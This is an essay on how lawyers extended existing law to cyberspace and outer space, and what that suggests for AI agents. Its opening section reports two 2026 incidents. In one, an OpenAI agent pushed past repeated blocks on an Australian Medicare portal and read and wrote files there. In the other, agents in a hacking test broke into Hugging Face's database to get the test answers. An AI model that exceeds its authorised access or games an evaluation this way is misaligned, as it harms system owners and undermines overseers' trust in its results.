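# How existing law was extended to cyberspace and outer space, and what that predicts for AI agents

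## How lawyers extend old rules to new things

When a new technology appears, or people begin to act in a new place, judges, diplomats and legislators have to decide whether existing rules cover it. International lawyers have faced this problem on a large scale in cyberspace and outer space. States mostly agreed that existing law applied to cyberspace, then argued about how to interpret it. For outer space, they added new treaties to the general law. AI agents now raise the same problem. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with little human approval. In 2026, several of them broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter.

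On 18 June 2026 (early morning on 19 June in Australia, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)), an agent belonging to the US company OpenAI entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Prime Minister of Australia said in a *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI's research team had assigned the agent to research public spending on medicines. The portal repeatedly blocked the agent, but it got in, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to the server. The government found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister as referring to "aggregated medical statistics". OpenAI did not notify the agency that runs the portal until 10 September.

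OpenAI (2026) disclosed the other incident in July 2026. Its agents had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, and the agents went to Hugging Face's production database for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's security team detected the activity and stopped it.

Nobody told the agents to enter either system. The agent in the Medicare case had a harmless research question, while the agents in the Hugging Face case had instructions to find and exploit weaknesses inside a closed test, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work. Lawyers may well reach different conclusions about what OpenAI should have foreseen in each case. As Hall noted in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, nobody had taken this kind of autonomous hacking to court by late September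 2026, so lawyers have to work from rules made for other things.

Lawyers have three techniques for bringing new things under the law. They can interpret the words of an existing rule to include the new thing. They can apply a rule by analogy to something outside its words, because the new thing resembles what the rule covers in the respect that matters. Or they can write special rules for the new domain, called *lex specialis*, which add to the general law or displace it. There is no sharp line between interpretation and analogy, and the word "extension" covers both.

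### Interpretation

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out how to interpret a treaty. Under Article 31, an interpreter begins with the ordinary meaning of the treaty's terms, read in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any side agreements the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter must then take account of later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means, later practice that shows such an agreement, and other rules of international law that apply between them. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended one. Under Article 32, the interpreter may also consult the drafting records, but only to confirm the result or to determine the meaning when the result is obscure or absurd.

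That order suits new things fairly well. A treaty's text, purpose and later practice can settle whether it covers a new technology. The drafting records are unlikely to, because the diplomats cannot have discussed a technology they had never heard of.

A dispute over a river shows how far the method can extend the meaning of an old word. In 1858 Costa Rica and Nicaragua agreed that the San Juan River belonged to Nicaragua, but that Costa Rica would have a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". In 2005 Costa Rica took Nicaragua to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. Nicaragua read the phrase as "with articles of trade", which would let Costa Rican boats carry only goods for sale. Costa Rica read it as "for the purposes of commerce", which would also let them carry passengers, including tourists.

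In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice first considered the word "objetos", which can mean either objects or purposes. Nicaragua read it as objects and Costa Rica as purposes. The judges agreed with Costa Rica on ordinary textual grounds. Nicaragua's reading made nonsense of the rest of the treaty's sentence, which refers to commerce "with Nicaragua", and another article of the same treaty used the word to mean purposes. An earlier treaty, signed in 1857 but never ratified, had used a different phrase, "artículos de comercio", for goods.

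"Comercio" was harder, because Nicaragua could argue that in 1858 the word had meant trade in goods. The Court set out a general presumption that parties intended a term's meaning to evolve if the term was generic, they knew its meaning was likely to change over time, and their treaty was of continuing duration. According to Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ’s Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009), the 2009 meaning therefore governs rather than the 1858 one. Commerce in 2009 included carrying paying passengers, so the treaty right did too.

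Two smaller rulings in the same judgment make it apply more widely. The Court used Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention even though Nicaragua had never joined the Convention and the river treaty was more than a century older. It did so because the articles reflect customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states consistently do and accept as binding. The Court also refused to read Costa Rica's right narrowly just because it limited Nicaragua's sovereignty, though it saw no reason to read the right especially broadly either. A state that objects to extending an old treaty therefore can't rely only on its loss of freedom of action and needs an argument from the treaty itself.

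The presumption has limits. It rests on what the parties probably intended, and it works for broad words in treaties meant to last. A treaty that lists particular devices is much harder to extend to new ones. The reasoning also had critics from the start. Judge Gilbert Guillaume agreed with the result for different reasons, and the international lawyer Marko Milanovic thought the Court's approach to interpretation was confused, as Opinio Juris reported.

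For technology, the better-known authority is the Court's 1996 advisory opinion to the UN General Assembly on the legality of the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Governments signed the UN Charter, which limits when states may use force, on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first atomic test. Much of the law of armed conflict, which governs how belligerents may fight, goes back to conferences at The Hague in 1899 and 1907. The people who wrote these rules could not have had nuclear weapons in mind, but the judges applied both bodies of law anyway. They reasoned that the Charter's provisions on force name no particular weapon and so apply whatever weapon a state uses. They also reasoned that the basic principles of the law of armed conflict, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, are humanitarian and so apply to all weapons, including future ones.

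In the same opinion, the Court applied general principles to nuclear weapons but refused to extend a specific prohibition to them. People who cite the opinion tend to leave out this refusal. Some states had argued that old treaty bans on poison and poisoned weapons covered nuclear weapons because of what radiation does to the body. The Court disagreed because, in practice, states had understood those bans to cover weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate, and had never treated them as bans on nuclear weapons.

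The judges agreed that the old law applied, but they split seven to seven on the central question of what it required, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The advisory opinion does not bind states, but it carries great weight with lawyers who think that existing law can cover a new technology.

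### Analogy

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, compared the AI agent to an employee. If a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Weil wrote, as quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, OpenAI would be liable for the intrusion. His comparison relies on vicarious liability, the rule that one person, typically an employer, is liable for a wrong committed by another, however careful the employer was.

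To extend that rule to an AI agent, a lawyer has to explain the rule's purpose. A common explanation is that employers should bear the harm their workers cause because they choose the workers, direct the work and profit from it. The same reasons apply to a company that gives a task to an AI agent. But vicarious liability makes an employer liable for somebody else's wrong, and courts have so far not treated software as capable of committing one. Weil concedes that the law treats the AI agent "very differently, at least for now", and Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, does not expect courts to change this yet. When an analogy fails, it is generally because the other side accepts the likeness but points to a difference that matters more.

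Many legal systems forbid analogy in criminal law when it would work against the accused, because people must be able to know in advance what is a crime. The 1998 Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, expressly bans such analogies. A prosecutor who wants to charge a company over an AI agent's break-in must therefore fit the facts within the words of an existing offence. If they do not fit, only a legislature can make such conduct a crime.

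### Special rules

The river case also shows how special rules can take priority over general ones. Besides the 1858 treaty, Costa Rica relied on general customary rules about navigation on international rivers. Nicaragua denied that such rules existed and argued that the treaty would supersede them if they did. The Court saw no need to decide whether they existed, because the treaty completely defined the rules of navigation on that stretch of the San Juan. General rules could apply, at most, where no treaty excluded them.

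Writing special rules lets lawmakers specify exactly what they want, which reinterpreting old rules does not. But under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, although its rules may in time become custom and bind all states. A new reading of an old treaty, by contrast, applies to every state that is already a party. A new treaty on AI agents would at first bind only the states that joined, and the states with the largest AI companies might stay out.

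A national legislature does not have this problem on its own territory. After the Medicare incident, the Australian government set up a taskforce to find out whether anyone had broken the law and whether the law was adequate. In November 2026 ministers announced a dedicated AI safety regulator with power to impose penalties (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The review behind the plan also suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if it developed an AI model that engaged in harmful conduct and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. When reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, the prime minister did not answer directly. The proposed offence would make that question easier to answer, since a prosecutor would need to prove only what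 the company failed to do.

### International law and domestic law

The Medicare incident raises legal questions at two levels that are often confused. International law governs relations between states, and under it Australia might have a complaint against the United States. Domestic law, the law of one country, governs companies and people, and under it Australian authorities might prosecute or sue OpenAI. An answer at one level does not settle the other, so OpenAI could be liable in an Australian court even if the United States has breached no international obligation. The Hugging Face incident mainly involves domestic law because both companies are based in the United States.

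The central body of law between states is state responsibility, which determines when a state answers for a breach of its obligations and what it then owes. A state acts only through people and organisations, so a lawyer must first show that the conduct counts as the state's own, a legal step called attribution. Identification is the factual step of finding out who or what carried out the act. Cyber specialists often call both steps "attribution", but the Medicare case shows the difference. Identification is complete because OpenAI has said that the agent was its own, while attribution to the United States looks very doubtful. Cory Alpert wrote in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that there is no suggestion that Washington or OpenAI ordered the intrusion.

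When a private group carries out an act, the strict test for attributing it to a state is effective control, which makes the state responsible only if it directed or controlled the specific operation. A state can also be at fault for failing in due diligence, its duty to take reasonable steps to stop others from using its territory to harm other states. If Australia had a case against the United States, it would more likely rest on due diligence than on effective control, because Australia would not have to prove that an official gave an order.

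Domestic law begins with legal persons, meaning anything the law lets hold rights and owe duties. Humans and companies are legal persons, but AI agents currently are not. An AI agent has a developer, who builds it, an operator, who runs or deploys it, and a user, who gives it a task. OpenAI was all three in both incidents, which makes them simpler than many future cases will be. A small business might one day deploy an AI agent that a large company built, and a customer might give it the instruction that leads to harm.

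A legal person can face a criminal case, brought by the state to punish, or a civil case, in which the injured party usually wants compensation. Many crimes require proof of a state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness (roughly, knowingly taking a serious risk). Civil liability often requires less. Under negligence, a company pays if it caused harm by failing to take reasonable care, so the parties argue about what it could have foreseen and what precautions it took. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm however careful it was. eNCA reported Tokson as saying that experts already disagree about which of these standards should apply when an AI agent breaks out of a test and causes damage.

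Agency law and computer science use the word "agent" differently. In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal, and can legally bind them. For example, an estate agent who signs a contract for a client can bind the client to it. An AI agent may do similar work, but whether it can be an agent in the legal sense is disputed.

### Four views on AI agents

Lawyers who write about AI agents hold four broad views, each with a precedent behind it.

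- Existing law is enough if lawyers interpret it well, as states found in cyberspace, where they accepted that international law applied without first writing a general treaty on how states should behave there.
- AI agents need special rules, as space activities did, for which states agreed by treaty to bear responsibility for private ventures and to pay for certain damage.
- AI agents fit the law of agency, so that whoever puts one to work should answer for it much as a principal answers for a legal agent.
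- AI agents should owe legal duties themselves, as companies do, although a company is no more a human being than a program is.

One person can hold more than one of these views. A lawyer may think that agency law covers most harm between companies and still want a treaty for harm between states. The views conflict once someone has to use them to decide a particular case.

One disagreement is over whether a state should be responsible for an AI agent that no official directed. Another is over rules that depend on intent or knowledge, which courts could apply to the software, apply only to the people behind it, or replace with rules about conduct. The camps also disagree about proof and about compensation, especially where nobody meant any harm and perhaps nobody was careless. Proof can depend on what a company discloses. Australian officials learned whose agent had entered the Medicare portal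 because OpenAI wrote to them, and they might not have found out if the company had been less forthcoming.

The remaining disagreement is about the precedents. Cyberspace and outer space were new places, but states, companies and people still made the decisions there and could answer for them. Lawyers who extended old rules to satellites and computer networks could still assume that a person had decided on the act in question. An AI agent is a new kind of actor in places that the law already covers. In the Medicare case, as far as anyone has shown, a person decided only that the agent should look up figures on medicine spending.

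## The view that existing law is enough: the record in cyberspace

Lawyers who think existing law can handle AI agents often point to cyberspace. Courts and governments still apply most of the old rules there, although some experts predicted in the 1990s that those rules would fail. States have also agreed, in a series of UN reports, that international law governs what they do with computers, but they have agreed on far less about what that law requires.

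### The debate of the 1990s

In *Law and Borders* (1996), the American lawyers David Johnson and David Post argued that cyberspace needed a law of its own. They gave four reasons why laws normally apply by territory. A government has physical power over the people and things on its territory, and what people do there mostly affects others nearby. Its residents have some say in the rules, and travellers know when they reach a border that the rules are about to change. Johnson and Post thought none of this held online, where anyone can reach a website from anywhere and its owner may not know which country a reader is in. They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place, with a border made of screens and passwords. Network operators and users would develop the rules inside it, and territorial governments would largely defer to them.

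Jack Goldsmith, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998) that online transactions still take place between people in real places, and that people had long been harming each other across borders by post and telephone. Courts already had rules for deciding which country's law applied. Johnson and Post worried that every country would regulate every website at once. Goldsmith replied that a country can enforce its law only against people or property within its reach, so a small publisher with no assets abroad has little to fear from foreign courts. He added that enforcement didn't have to be perfect, because a law can reduce an activity by making it more expensive or inconvenient.

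A French case soon supported him. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo, a US company, to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site. Yahoo objected that it could not tell where its users were. Court-appointed experts estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 per cent of French users from their internet addresses, and more if it asked the rest where they were. Early in 2001 Yahoo banned most such items from its auctions.

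Frank Easterbrook, a US federal judge, made a broader objection to cyberlaw at a 1996 conference. Many court cases involve people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them, but general rules of contract, property and negligence decide those cases. Easterbrook therefore thought that a course on "the law of the horse" would teach students very little. He argued that lawyers should get the general rules right and then apply them to computer networks. He also expected legislators to make mistakes if they wrote special rules for a fast-changing technology.

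Lawrence Lessig, then a professor at Harvard Law School, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that lawyers could learn something general from cyberspace. Law constrains people, but so do social norms, prices and what Lessig called architecture, the way their surroundings are built. The old rule against selling pornography to children relied on the fact that a shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child. In the 1990s the owner of a website could not, because of the way engineers had designed the network, and engineers could change the design. A lawyer who simply applied the old rule online would miss both this difference and the possibility that a legislature might do better to regulate the design.

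Goldsmith's argument supports applying existing law to AI agents, because although an agent has no address, the company that runs it does. Australian authorities, for example, know where to find OpenAI. Lessig's argument is a reason to check whether an old rule depends on a fact about people that is not true of software, such as that an intruder knows when somebody has refused entry.

The old rules failed most clearly in criminal law. In the mid-1980s Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen used other people's passwords to get into Prestel, a British computer information service. Prosecutors charged them with forgery, arguing that they had made a false "instrument" by entering the passwords. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this argument in 1988, and Parliament made unauthorised access a crime in the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Easterbrook's advice works less well in criminal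 cases, where judges are not allowed to stretch a rule against the accused.

### How states agreed that international law applies

The 1990s debate was about domestic law. The same question about law between states went to the United Nations, where the security of information and communications technologies has been on the General Assembly's agenda since 1999 (Gronke and Steinbrecher 2026, *International law*). In 2013 a group of government experts recognised for the first time that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of these technologies. The group's members came from only 15 states, but these included the United States, Russia and China. In 2015 another expert group listed the principles it thought most important, including the ban on force and the duty not to intervene in other states' internal affairs. It also noted the principles of humanity,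 necessity, proportionality and distinction, which come from the law of armed conflict, but it did not name that body of law.

The next expert group ended in 2017 without a report, partly because its members could not agree on how international law applies. Cuba's expert publicly objected to wording on self-defence and the law of armed conflict that Cuba thought would help turn cyberspace into a theatre of war. The process recovered in 2021, when an expert group stated that the law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations, though only during armed conflicts. That year a working group open to all UN members also reaffirmed by consensus that international law applies. Its report was less detailed, but Gronke and Steinbrecher think it carried particular weight because every member state had agreed to it.

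A second working group met from 2021 to 2025, and its members disagreed about what to do next. According to Gronke and Steinbrecher, one camp, including the EU, Japan, South Korea and Israel, thought existing law was sufficient and wanted to work out how it applies. Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and others wanted new binding rules. Brazil and the Philippines thought the two approaches were compatible, because discussing existing law might show where it needed additions.

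The working group adopted its last report by consensus on 11 July 2025. Global Partners Digital (2025), an organisation that follows these talks, reported that the chair had cut earlier consensus language on the applicability of international law from the final version. Some of that language survived in the overview of the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), where states reaffirm that international law is "applicable and essential" to peace and security in this field. They also reaffirm eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour, which are special rules of a kind but not binding. But the negotiators dropped all explicit language on the law of armed conflict.

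The United Nations General Assembly endorsed the report in resolution 80/16 and started a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, in 2026. According to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*, the Mechanism will hold a plenary every year and a review conference every five years. It held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July. States adopted agendas for the 2026 and 2027 plenaries but argued about how to appoint the leaders of the Mechanism's two thematic groups, which are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December. Some states also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026). EU Cyber Direct concluded that states had carried their unresolved dispute over new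 binding rules into the permanent forum. The forum works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

The July session also provides the most recent evidence of what governments think. The EU's delegate said there that over 100 states have now published positions on how international law applies, alone or in a group (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026, automatic transcript). In 2021, the vast majority of states were still silent, according to Hollis's *A Brief Primer on International Law and Cyberspace* (2021). But the new count includes the African Union's common position and the EU's declaration, and the two organisations together have more than 80 members. Nigeria, speaking for the African Group, said that each state keeps the right to set out its own legal position. Many of the 100 have therefore endorsed a shared text without saying what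 they would do in a case of their own.

### The case for relying on existing law

South Korea made the strongest version of the argument at the July session. Its delegate said that existing law already gives states enough to govern conduct in cyberspace, so they should clarify and enforce it rather than negotiate new treaties. Ireland's delegate said that there are certainly gaps in states' shared understanding of the law, but that Ireland does not yet see gaps in the law itself. States can close a gap in understanding by publishing their views and working through scenarios.

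Small states added a practical argument for relying on existing law. Kiribati, a Pacific country of 120,000 people, sent three delegates, who handled cybersecurity, incident response and legal work between them. Its government spent three years negotiating the UN Convention against Cybercrime, and its networks were no better defended at the end. Kiribati wants time to learn to use the existing rules before taking on new ones, though it does not oppose new rules. Existing law also protects a small state immediately, even against powerful countries that would never join a new treaty.

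Russia and Iran drew the opposite conclusion from the same convention, which opened for signature in October 2025 and, according to Russia's delegate, had 78 signatures by July 2026. Iran argued that nobody would have needed to negotiate the convention if existing law had been enough. This is a fair point against anyone who claims that cyberspace has needed no new law, and the Prestel case supports it. But the convention deals mainly with crimes by individuals and cooperation between police forces. It does not cover when states may hack each other, which was the question in the UN reports. A supporter of existing law can therefore accept new criminal statutes and still deny that relations between states need a new treaty.

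Existing law seems to cover AI agents when a government orders the operation. The Charter and the general rules of state responsibility do not mention computers, but states agreed that they cover computers anyway. They do not mention AI either, so a government that used an AI agent to attack another country's power grid would be in the same legal position as one that used human hackers. However, the UN discussions were about the use of technology by states, and nobody in the Australian or American government had decided to send an AI agent into the Medicare portal. EU Cyber Direct also notes that the working group had no mandate to address AI, and that AI is introducing forms of autonomy that strain norms written for conduct under human direction.

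### The Tallinn Manuals

Because the UN reports give so little detail about how the law applies, much of that detail comes from a private project. Jensen (2018), in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, traces the project to a wave of cyber attacks on Estonia in 2007. The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, then invited a group of international lawyers to set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. Michael Schmitt, an American professor and former military lawyer, directed the work. The first manual, published in 2013, covers war and the use of force. The second, *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), adds rules for peacetime, bringing the total to 154.

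The experts adopted a rule only if all of them agreed on its wording, and recorded their disagreements in a commentary on it. This makes the rules look more settled than they are, since two experts could accept the same sentence and disagree about how it applies in nearly every case. The experts for the first manual came almost entirely from Western countries. The second group had a few members from elsewhere, including China, and its organisers consulted more than 50 governments on drafts.

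Neither manual is legally binding, because the experts wrote in a personal capacity and no state has adopted the manuals as law. A court could still consult them, like other scholarship, as evidence of what the law is. The experts meant to describe the law as it stood, not improve it, and such a description goes out of date. Boer's *Lex Lata Comes with a Date* opens with a quotation that gives the date of the description as June 2012. Government lawyers still use the manuals because for years little else was as detailed.

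### An extension that held: the ban on force

The experts' best-known success concerns Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans the threat or use of force between states. The first step was easy because the International Court of Justice had already reasoned, in its nuclear weapons opinion, that the Charter's provisions on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. The text therefore does not exclude malicious code.

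The harder step was to decide which cyber operations count as force, because an act can hurt a country without being force. At the conference that drafted the UN Charter in 1945, Brazil proposed extending the ban on force to economic pressure, and the other delegations rejected the idea. A cyber operation that blows up a pipeline resembles a bombing, but one that only costs a country money is more like the economic pressure they left out of the ban.

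To define a use of force, the Tallinn experts borrowed a phrase from the Court's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States. The Court had held that arming and training rebels was a use of force against Nicaragua, but that merely funding them was not. It had also distinguished an armed attack, which is force grave enough to permit self-defence, from a mere frontier incident by its "scale and effects". The experts applied the phrase to the lower threshold, use of force, as well. Under their rule, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one.

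A lawyer who applies the rule therefore asks whether a conventional attack with the same results would have been a use of force. In 2013 a hacker in Iran got into the control system of the Bowman Dam, a small dam in New York State. If the hacker had opened the gate and flooded houses, a lawyer would have compared the intrusion to a bomb that breached the dam, and a state that ordered it would have used force. But the gate was disconnected for maintenance and nothing happened, so there was no damage to compare with a bomb's.

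For less obvious cases, the experts listed factors they expected governments to consider. The most important is severity. Others include how quickly and directly the harm follows, how far the operation intrudes into protected systems, whether anyone can measure its effects, and whether it has a military character. The experts presented these factors as a guide to how states would probably react and did not claim the law requires states to consider them.

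Many governments, including those of Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, have since adopted the comparison in their national positions, and the African Union's 2024 common position also uses it. It has worked because it let lawyers reuse an existing rule and body of decisions about physical force. It also avoids questions about the technology because it depends on the results of an operation, not on how the attacker produced them. For the same reason, it would extend easily to an operation that a state carried out with an AI agent.

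Agreement weakens as the physical damage gets smaller. The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, was serious enough to permit self-defence. France has said that an operation without physical effects might still be a use of force, and the Netherlands has not ruled this out for very serious financial damage. Cuba's delegate said in July 2026 that a cyber operation lacks the physical characteristics of an armed attack. No international court has yet applied the test to a cyber operation, so the only evidence of its success is what governments say they would do.

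### Where agreement stopped: sovereignty

Most cyber operations do no physical damage. Hackers copy files, read correspondence or lock people out of systems for a while. Whether such an operation breaks international law depends largely on how one understands sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory.

Every government accepts that sovereignty exists in cyberspace. The United Kingdom regards it as a principle that underlies other rules but cannot itself be breached by a cyber operation. Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, said in 2018 that he could not derive a specific prohibition from sovereignty. On the British view, a cyber operation below the level of force is unlawful only if it breaks another rule, usually the ban on intervention, which applies to coercion in matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself. At the July 2026 session, the British delegate cited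 UK statements on intervention, countermeasures and the use of force, and did not mention sovereignty.

France set out the contrary view in 2019. It regards sovereignty as a rule that another state can breach by penetrating French systems without permission or by producing effects on French territory by digital means. The African Union takes a similarly strict view in its common position, under which any unauthorised access by a state to infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful, with no minimum level of harm. In its 2024 common declaration, the EU also says that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty.

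Other governments accept that sovereignty is a rule but require some effect before they call an operation a breach. Costa Rica's delegate said in July 2026 that an operation can matter legally when it causes physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. The Tallinn experts had held a similar view, but disagreed among themselves about operations that fall short of a permanent loss of function, such as planting malware or deleting data.

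If an American government agency, rather than a company, had sent the AI agent in the Medicare incident, whether there was a breach would depend on which view applied. Under the African Union's position, entering the portal without permission would be enough. Under Costa Rica's approach, the answer would depend on what the agent did to the server, and reading statistical files would probably not suffice. Under the British view, there would be a breach only if the agency had tried to coerce Australia, and research into medicine spending is hardly coercion.

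Each government has something to gain from its own answer. If sovereignty is a rule, a victim state can accuse an intruder of breaking the law and may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the intruder stop. The rule would also restrict the victim's own intelligence agencies and military hackers. That may help explain why countries with strong cyber forces have been cautious, although France has such forces and accepts the rule.

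### Where agreement stopped: due diligence

In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The Court stated that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty also covers harmful computer traffic.

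The Tallinn experts thought states have an obligation of due diligence in cyberspace, and wrote a rule under which a state must take all feasible measures to stop cyber operations from its territory that have serious adverse consequences for other states. The African Union and the EU agree in their common positions. In the UN reports, however, states listed due diligence among the voluntary norms and wrote that they "should" not knowingly allow such use of their territory. Britain has argued from this that no binding rule specific to cyberspace has yet formed. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support any general obligation of due diligence. Delegates' wording reflected this disagreement at the July 2026 session, where Estonia referred to the "obligation of due diligence" and Vanuatu to "due diligence expectations".

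This dispute could matter more for AI agents than any other in cyber law. Private companies build and run most AI agents, so one government's complaint against another would often have to be about what the other failed to prevent. In the Medicare case, Australia's most promising claim would rest on a duty that the United States does not accept. Even if that duty were binding, it would apply only if the state knew about the harmful activity, or perhaps was in a position to know, and it would then require only reasonable steps. In July, South Africa's delegate described a modest version of the duty, under which a state that receives notice of harmful activity from its territory must take reasonable steps to address it. That version would not cover an intrusion that ends before anyone gives notice.

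### Where agreement stopped: data in war

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects. In the 1980s the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes this body of law, described an "object" as something visible and tangible. Most of the Tallinn experts concluded that data is therefore not an object. On their reading, an army that deleted a country's pension records would not have attacked a civilian object unless the deletion also caused physical harm or stopped a physical system from working.

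Some of the experts disagreed, since deleting essential civilian data can hurt people more than destroying a building. They preferred to interpret "object" according to the rule's purpose, which is to spare civilians from the effects of war. Israel and Denmark have sided with the narrow reading, while Norway and Romania treat data as an object. France protects the content of civilian data, such as bank and medical records, without relying wholly on the word "object".

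At the July 2026 session, Israel's delegate said rules from the physical world should be examined carefully before anyone applies them to cyberspace, and gave data as an example because it has no meaningful physical form. CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026) reported that the Red Cross asked states at the same session to pay particular attention to protecting civilian data. The International Court of Justice faced a similar choice over the word "comercio" in the San Juan River case and chose the modern meaning. A broad reading of "object" that includes data would be easier to defend if states had shown in practice that they shared it.

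In all three disputes, lawyers have trouble with harm that has no close physical counterpart. They could extend the ban on force by comparing a cyber operation with a bomb, but they have no such comparison for a copied file or a deleted database. Both 2026 incidents were intrusions without physical damage, so they fall in the part of cyber law that states have settled least.

### What states do after a cyber operation

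Governments can accept a rule in a speech and ignore it during an incident. In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), the Israeli international lawyers Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany examined whether states used the Tallinn rules. They chose eleven cyber operations that had become public after the first manual appeared, drawing on databases of major incidents kept by two American research institutes. For each operation, they compared the manual's rules with how the target described what had happened, whether it blamed another state, how it responded and what the accused state said.

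One case covered a long series of attacks in which hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, as well as the intrusion at the Bowman Dam. American officials asked other governments to help cut off the traffic. In 2016 the Justice Department announced criminal charges against seven Iranians who, it said, had worked for companies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Officials described the attacks as crimes and chose to prosecute individuals rather than accuse Iran of violating American sovereignty or breaking some other international rule. The study also covered the 2014 attack on the film company Sony Pictures, which the United States blamed on North Korea, and the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee before the 2016 US election.

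Efrony and Shany concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn rules, and that states differed in how much they wanted legal certainty. Governments often kept quiet or spoke vaguely, and treated international law as one option among several when choosing a response. Efrony and Shany thought this might change, because states increasingly needed to respond together and would need common rules to do so.

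This is the best evidence against a reassuring reading of the UN reports, but the sample is small and leans towards attacks on the United States, which had its own reasons for caution. It covers only operations that became public, and governments may have exchanged legal complaints in private that a researcher would not see.

A more basic reply is that silence does not amount to rejection. A government that has been hacked may say nothing about the law because an accusation would reveal how its spies know who did it, because the public would then expect it to retaliate, or because it wants to use the same methods itself. In 2018 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, concluded that a failure to react over time can count as acceptance of a practice, but only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. States that do not know who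 hacked them, or have no lawyers to assess the operation, are hardly in a position to react. Brazil told the July 2026 session that a lack of formal protest cannot count as acquiescence.

This reply does little to help the manual's supporters, because silence does not show that states accept a rule either, and customary law needs positive evidence. In 2018 there was little such evidence for the disputed rules. Positions published since then have supplied much more, including the African Union's, which is clear on sovereignty. They also show that states disagree about some of the rules, which their silence had partly hidden.

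States' conduct after actual incidents has changed less. In October 2018 Britain accused Russian military intelligence of a series of cyber attacks "in flagrant violation of international law". This was a much stronger statement than most in Efrony and Shany's cases, but Britain did not say which rules Russia had broken. Hollis observed in 2021 that governments still rarely mentioned international law when they accused each other of cyber operations. Some had begun to make accusations and impose sanctions together, as Efrony and Shany had expected, but they did not judge the operations against legal rules. In 2022 Albania blamed Iran for an attack on its government's computer systems and broke off diplomatic relations. A state may break off relations at any time, so Albania did not have to show that Iran had broken any law.

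## The view that special rules are needed: the record in outer space

Lawyers who want special rules for AI agents usually accept that general international law covers these agents, but regard it as only a minimum. Under general international law, a state is rarely responsible for what a private company does, and it normally owes compensation only if it has broken a rule. If a company causes an accident abroad, the victim's state may therefore have no claim against another state. States closed both gaps for outer space with treaties in 1967 and 1972. A court probably could not have reached the same result by interpreting older law.

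Supporters of special rules also doubt that unwritten law can keep up, because custom can take decades to form and a new domain has no history to draw on. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) quotes Soviet space lawyers who made this argument in the 1970s. They thought that activities on Earth and in space were too different for the same rules, so customs developed on Earth could not simply carry over. They also had a political reason to prefer treaties, since colonial powers had shaped much of the older custom.

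### The analogies that lawyers tried after Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It passed over other countries many times a day, and the Soviet Union had not asked their permission. The obvious law to extend to satellites was the law of the air. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, with no stated upper limit. Read literally, the convention might have let any country forbid satellites overhead.

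No government formally protested. An aircraft can fly around a country that refuses it entry, but a satellite passes over whichever countries lie beneath its orbit as the Earth turns. Requiring consent would have given many countries a veto over each launch. The United States also had a reason to stay quiet, because it was planning reconnaissance satellites and wanted a precedent for free passage. Governments dropped the airspace analogy but have never agreed where airspace ends. In 1976 several equatorial countries claimed the parts of geostationary orbit above them, but other states did not accept the claim.

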